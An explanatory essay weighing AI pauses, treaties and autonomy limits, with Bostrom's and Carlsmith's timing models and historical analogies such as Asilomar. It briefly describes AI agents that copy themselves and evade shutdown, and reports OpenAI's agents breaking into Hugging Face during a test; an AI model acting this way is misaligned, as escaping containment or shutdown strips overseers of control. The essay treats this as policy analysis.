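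If sanctions failed, a country might corrupt a dangerous project's software, cut its power or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre. A cyberattack would usually be less likely to kill people than a bomb, but it could spread to other computers or fail without the attacker knowing. The other side might also repair the damage in secret.

A government that attacked a suspected site could also be wrong about what was there. Evidence of a site with 10,000 chips might include satellite images, electricity records and purchases of specialised equipment, but a building with 1,000 chips could look like a hospital from the air. Waiting for certainty might mean acting too late, while attacking on weak evidence might kill innocent people and destroy the agreement the government was trying to enforce.

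If the violator had nuclear weapons, an attack could start a war worse than many of the dangers the agreement was meant to prevent. Leaders might therefore be unwilling to attack, and the threat would not deter a violator that expected this. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also act against another country's. That is plausible for a small country's project, but much less so for one in the United States or China.

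Good verification makes force less necessary. If inspectors can detect a violation a year before it becomes dangerous, governments have time to demand an explanation, visit the site and impose sanctions. With only a few weeks' warning, an attack may be the only response that could work in time.

### When anyone can download the model

All these measures work only if someone can find the violator and has some power over it. That becomes unrealistic once a developer releases a model's weights to the public. Thousands of people may download them, and a regulator cannot get the copies back by fining the developer. Keep The Future Human warns that users can usually remove the model's safeguards too.

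A limit on autonomy would be especially hard to enforce. A company that hosts a model can require approvals, keep logs and close an account, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can remove the approvals and keep no logs. If the model needs only a few chips, the site would be far too small to identify from satellite images or electricity records. Future chips could be designed to block unapproved models, but Scher and colleagues point out that the owners of existing chips could decline to update them.

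The danger depends on what the model can do. An unsupervised hiring agent may treat applicants unfairly, and ordinary employment law can deal with much of that. But if a released model could automate AI research or help someone build a biological weapon, a few violators might defeat the whole agreement. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse.

An agent that could copy itself to new computers and evade shutdown would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that examined extreme responses, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding against such pulses. To prevent this, governments would have to test models for these abilities before release and protect the weights from theft.

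## How would we judge whether an alternative works?

Some people will evade any limit on AI, so perfect compliance is the wrong standard. A limit that a few people evade can still prevent a lot of harm, and one that everybody obeys can still cost more than it is worth. Seven questions apply to every proposal, from a company's short delay to a worldwide halt:

- **Coverage:** How much of the dangerous development does it stop? A rule for products on sale misses agents that developers use only in their own laboratories.
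- **Time gained:** How much later does the danger arrive? This can be far less than the length of the pause if research continues.
- **Use of the time:** What do people do with it that makes AI safer?
- **Benefits forgone:** Who goes without a cure or a useful service, and for how long?
- **Displacement:** Does the work stop, or does it move to a rival, another country or an army?
- **Power:** What could the people who run the scheme do with their authority?
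- **Ending:** Who can end it, and on what evidence?

An alternative that does better on one test can do worse on another. Wider coverage usually requires a more powerful enforcer, and an exemption for medical research saves lives but lets violators disguise banned work as medical research.

### What the time is for

A pause does little good if nobody uses the time. Carlsmith would spend it mainly on alignment research. Human researchers are few and slow, so if alignment is hard, they could need a very long pause. AI systems could do much of the research faster, but the rules would then have to let researchers run capable models on a lot of compute. A ban that also stopped this AI-assisted research would waste much of the time it gained.

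Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt today's researchers can solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains. Copying a brain into a computer might eventually be quicker, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

An extra year can also help in unplanned ways. Grace points out that relations between governments change often, and that public opinion can change within weeks, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020. People might therefore come to accept a longer delay during that year. But a proposal that depends on this hope is weaker than one that specifies which research it will fund.

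### What a year of delay costs

Carlsmith estimates that each year of waiting carries a 0.75% chance that the average person dies before safe superintelligence arrives, and a 0.1% chance that some other disaster ends civilisation. To be worthwhile, another year of waiting therefore has to lower the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

Suppose the risk from AI is 20% today, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year removes 2 percentage points, which is clearly worth the wait. Once the risk has fallen to 5%, another year removes only half a point. That is too little to justify waiting if you count only people alive now, but five times the reduction needed if you care mainly about civilisation's survival.

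The same calculation counts against some supporters of restraint. Carlsmith criticises those who would stop AI over a risk of 1% or less, or until it is proven safe, without asking how quickly the risk is falling. If research removes a tenth of a 1% risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which roughly equals the loss from the delay even on the most patient view.

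The harm from waiting could also grow during a pause if existing AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, or shrink if AI tools cure diseases. A limit on agents that doesn't restrict medical tools should therefore do less harm than a halt to all advanced AI.

### Why Bostrom favours shorter delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

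He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, so the risk of extinction must be below 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold falls to 33%.

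People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, they should launch superintelligence once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is how fast research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch when the risk reaches 19%.

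The table shows how much the results depend on m₀. The 2.5% column gives Bostrom's results, rounded. The other two columns use Carlsmith's rates in the same formula, and the last applies only if superintelligence would completely remove the other dangers to civilisation.

| If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | People now alive, 2.5% | People now alive, 0.75% | Civilisation, 0.1% |
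|---|---|---|---|
| Launch when the risk reaches | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| Wait if the risk starts at 5% | None | None | 16 years |
| Wait if it starts at 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| Wait if it starts at 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |

The waits differ less when research is faster. If research halved the risk every year, the waits starting from a 20% risk would be about 2.6, 4.4 and 7.1 years.

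Carlsmith thinks an annual death rate of 2.5% is much too high, although he has not fully traced the reason for the difference. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years an average person has left, which spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people die in old age. At 2.5%, 200 million people would die next year, while Bostrom himself puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Carlsmith's rate is therefore better for a delay of a few years. Over several decades it becomes too low, because the people alive today will grow old, so the longer waits in the middle column are too long.

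A larger disagreement is about whether future people count. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore them when the whole human future is at risk. Bostrom told critics that he endorses the narrower view, which leaves future people out, only as one part of a more complex answer. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

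Counting future people does not always justify a long wait, though. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against the other risks to civilisation and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. The formula above shows why, since even in the civilisation column, launching would be justified at a risk of nearly 5% if research removed only 2% of the remaining risk each year.

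Bostrom's results also change with assumptions that are hard to check. Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year. In the basic model, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after launch would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once. Precise delays from such a model deserve little confidence, but the model helps identify which facts and values matter.

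Bostrom advises moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers will learn most from the finished system. This plan is weak because it depends on the system staying contained while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had released them. If a more dangerous agent could do the same, the pause would have to begin earlier than Bostrom suggests.

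### What made earlier restraint hold or fail

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts that, after meetings in 1973, scientists called for a voluntary moratorium until an international conference could assess the danger. The conference took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and participants agreed that the containment around each experiment should match its estimated risk.

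This restraint had known drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes a Yale scientist who warned that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. But scientists also had a selfish reason to accept the precautions, since they feared that a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions" (*Trust in Science*). The US National Institutes of Health then made the principles binding on research it funded, and relaxed them as scientists came to understand the risks better (*Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*). By December 1978, new guidelines proposed that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* shows that European and American scientists had worked together on the change.

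Asilomar is a good example of restraint that ended when the evidence changed. It worked among a fairly small group of scientists, many of whom depended on public grants. Frontier developers have private money and paying customers, so no single funder can impose rules on them. The incidents of 2026 also gave people more reason to worry about agents.

Human cloning shows that restraint can last without a treaty. Every country at the UN agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. *Variations and voids* reports that in 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the decision for two years. In 2005 the UN adopted an ambiguous, non-binding declaration. UNESCO's members then resisted a binding convention for years, and *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) found no practical progress even after they became more open to one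 in 2015. Yet the international consensus against cloning babies remains, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*.

A proposal to limit AI could fail in the same way if it combined a widely supported ban, such as one on agents that copy themselves to evade shutdown, with disputed limits on ordinary research. Disapproval alone is also likely to have less effect on AI than on cloning babies, which never had a large industry behind it.

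For weapons bans, much depends on whether others can detect and punish violations. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts the chemical weapons ban as an arms control success, but notes that Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons in Syria with minimal consequences. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025), but it had no effective verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Military AI is likely to be even harder to verify, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), because software is intangible and civilian and military uses look alike.

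Nuclear treaties did better. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest verification system for each of three types of treaty, although weaker predecessors had failed significantly. The paper supports cautious optimism about verifying AI development that needs a lot of compute, but that optimism does not extend to an agent scaffold on someone's laptop.

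Restraint has also held when a lot of money was at stake. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three cases: nuclear power, climate engineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Cooling the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Korzekwa thinks social norms were a large part of the reason. Regulators also had reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful.

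Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was strongly tempted to develop these technologies. Most of the benefit of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, whereas an AI company can charge for its agents. He adds that norms against nuclear power can be useful without preventing every plant, but a single AI system might cause a global disaster. These cases also cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers chose technologies that people had already held back.

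### How restraint could do harm

Carlsmith worries most that restraint will concentrate power. This worry hardly applies to a company that slows down alone or to a national regulator. But an international coalition that enforces the limits may also build the most powerful AI, and could then use it against its members' rivals or citizens.

One reply is that an unrestrained race concentrates power too, in whichever company or government wins. A pause would give people time to prepare legal checks. Negotiators could also divide oversight among independent bodies and set an expiry date for their powers. An expiry date protects people from a permanent authority, but a violator could plan to wait until the powers expire.

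AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that existing institutions have held back nuclear power and climate engineering for a long time. This is good evidence that a country can restrain itself without tyranny, but weaker evidence about AI. Restraining AI may require governments to check for secret projects in other countries, which few felt a need to do for nuclear power.

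A second danger is that democracies slow down while authoritarian states do not. Carlsmith thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Even a treaty that everyone obeys could give China time to catch up, and China might use its gains to dominate others permanently.

Grace answers that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. The race also has its own dangers. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that other states may take extreme action to stop American AI if they see it as a severe threat, even if it could not give the United States dominance. The United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use AI to dominate them.

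Looser rules also do not guarantee a lead. AI Impacts observes that Russia and China approved Covid vaccines earlier than Western countries but had less effective ones, because the best medical research was still in the West. The comparison is not very reassuring for AI, since the leading Chinese models are only months behind Western ones.

Backlash is harder to predict, and Bostrom lists several ways it could happen. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If campaigners warn of disaster and none occurs, the public may stop listening. AI companies might also unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

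Grace doubts that researchers would treat a call for caution as an attack. In a survey she cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5% to 10%. The employees' July 2026 request for the means to slow AI supports her point. She also worries little about clumsy regulation, because badly designed rules usually slow things down anyway. That may be true if the aim is to slow the whole field, but a clumsy limit on agents could delay a harmless hospital tool and fail to cover a dangerous scaffold.

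The last danger is a sudden jump in AI capabilities when limits end. Suppose a pause stops large training runs for three years, but the world's supply of chips doubles every year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months. Developers would then have eight times as many chips and methods about 23 times as efficient. Their next models could match what the old methods would have produced with roughly 180 times as much compute as before the pause, and nobody would have had a chance to adapt to the steps in between.

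A real pause would probably slow both trends, so the jump should be smaller. Governments could reduce it further by limiting chip production and by lifting the limits in stages, with a safety review at each stage. The jump is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't justify rejecting every pause.

Bostrom also fears the opposite problem, a pause that never ends. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, they can keep postponing the launch. Grace finds a permanent halt very hard to believe. The historical record is mixed. Scientists relaxed the DNA rules within four years, but opposition and regulation have held back nuclear power for decades. Korzekwa explains that building fewer plants also gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer, so the restraint partly sustained itself.

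### Comparing three proposals

The table applies the seven tests to Anthropic's six-week training delay, a national law that makes agents stop and wait for a person after a set number of actions, and the draft treaty that would halt large training runs.

| Test | Company delay | National ceiling on autonomy | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One company's next model | All agents in the country, if the law includes laboratories | Most large training runs, if the United States and China join, but not most scaffolds |
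| Time gained | A median of two to three days, by one forecast | Unknown, and little if laboratories are exempt | Perhaps a few years |
| Use of the time | Better security and alignment for that model | Checking agents' work as they do it | Alignment research, mostly on weaker models |
| Benefits forgone | Very few | Speed, especially in software | Whatever stronger AI would have provided |
| Displacement | Slightly towards rivals | To other countries and downloaded models | To secret projects and countries outside the treaty |
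| Power | Almost no new power | A regulator that need not build AI | A council led by two governments |
| Ending | The company resumes training | Legislators change the law | Members agree to end it, or it collapses |

The company delay is the safest of the three and achieves the least. At a death rate of 0.75% a year, the average person has about a 0.005% chance of dying during a delay of two and a half days and so missing the benefits. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by even that much, and better protection against theft might be enough to do that. Bostrom also likes this kind of pause because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up.

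The ceiling on autonomy is the only alternative that directly limits how long agents act alone. It would keep most of the benefits of AI, and legislators could raise the limit for one industry at a time. But it depends on people noticing mistakes before approving them, and they often don't. It would also let developers keep training more capable models, so it would do more to prevent accidents at work than to delay superintelligence.

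The treaty could gain the most time, but it also has the most ways to go wrong. By Carlsmith's estimates, a three-year halt would have to lower the risk from AI by between 0.3 and 3 percentage points in total to be worthwhile. That seems achievable if the risk is anywhere near 20%. But if the treaty also raised the chance of a world war or a permanent dictatorship by several percentage points, it could do more harm than good. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should reject a treaty this strict but would still have good reason to support the ceiling.

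Some of these judgements could be tested cheaply. Anthropic could have outsiders try to steal a model's weights before and after the delay. Before deciding whether to raise the ceiling, a regulator could slip harmful requests into agents' work and count how many of those requests people stop. Governments considering a treaty could hide a cluster of chips in a willing country and see how long inspectors take to find it.
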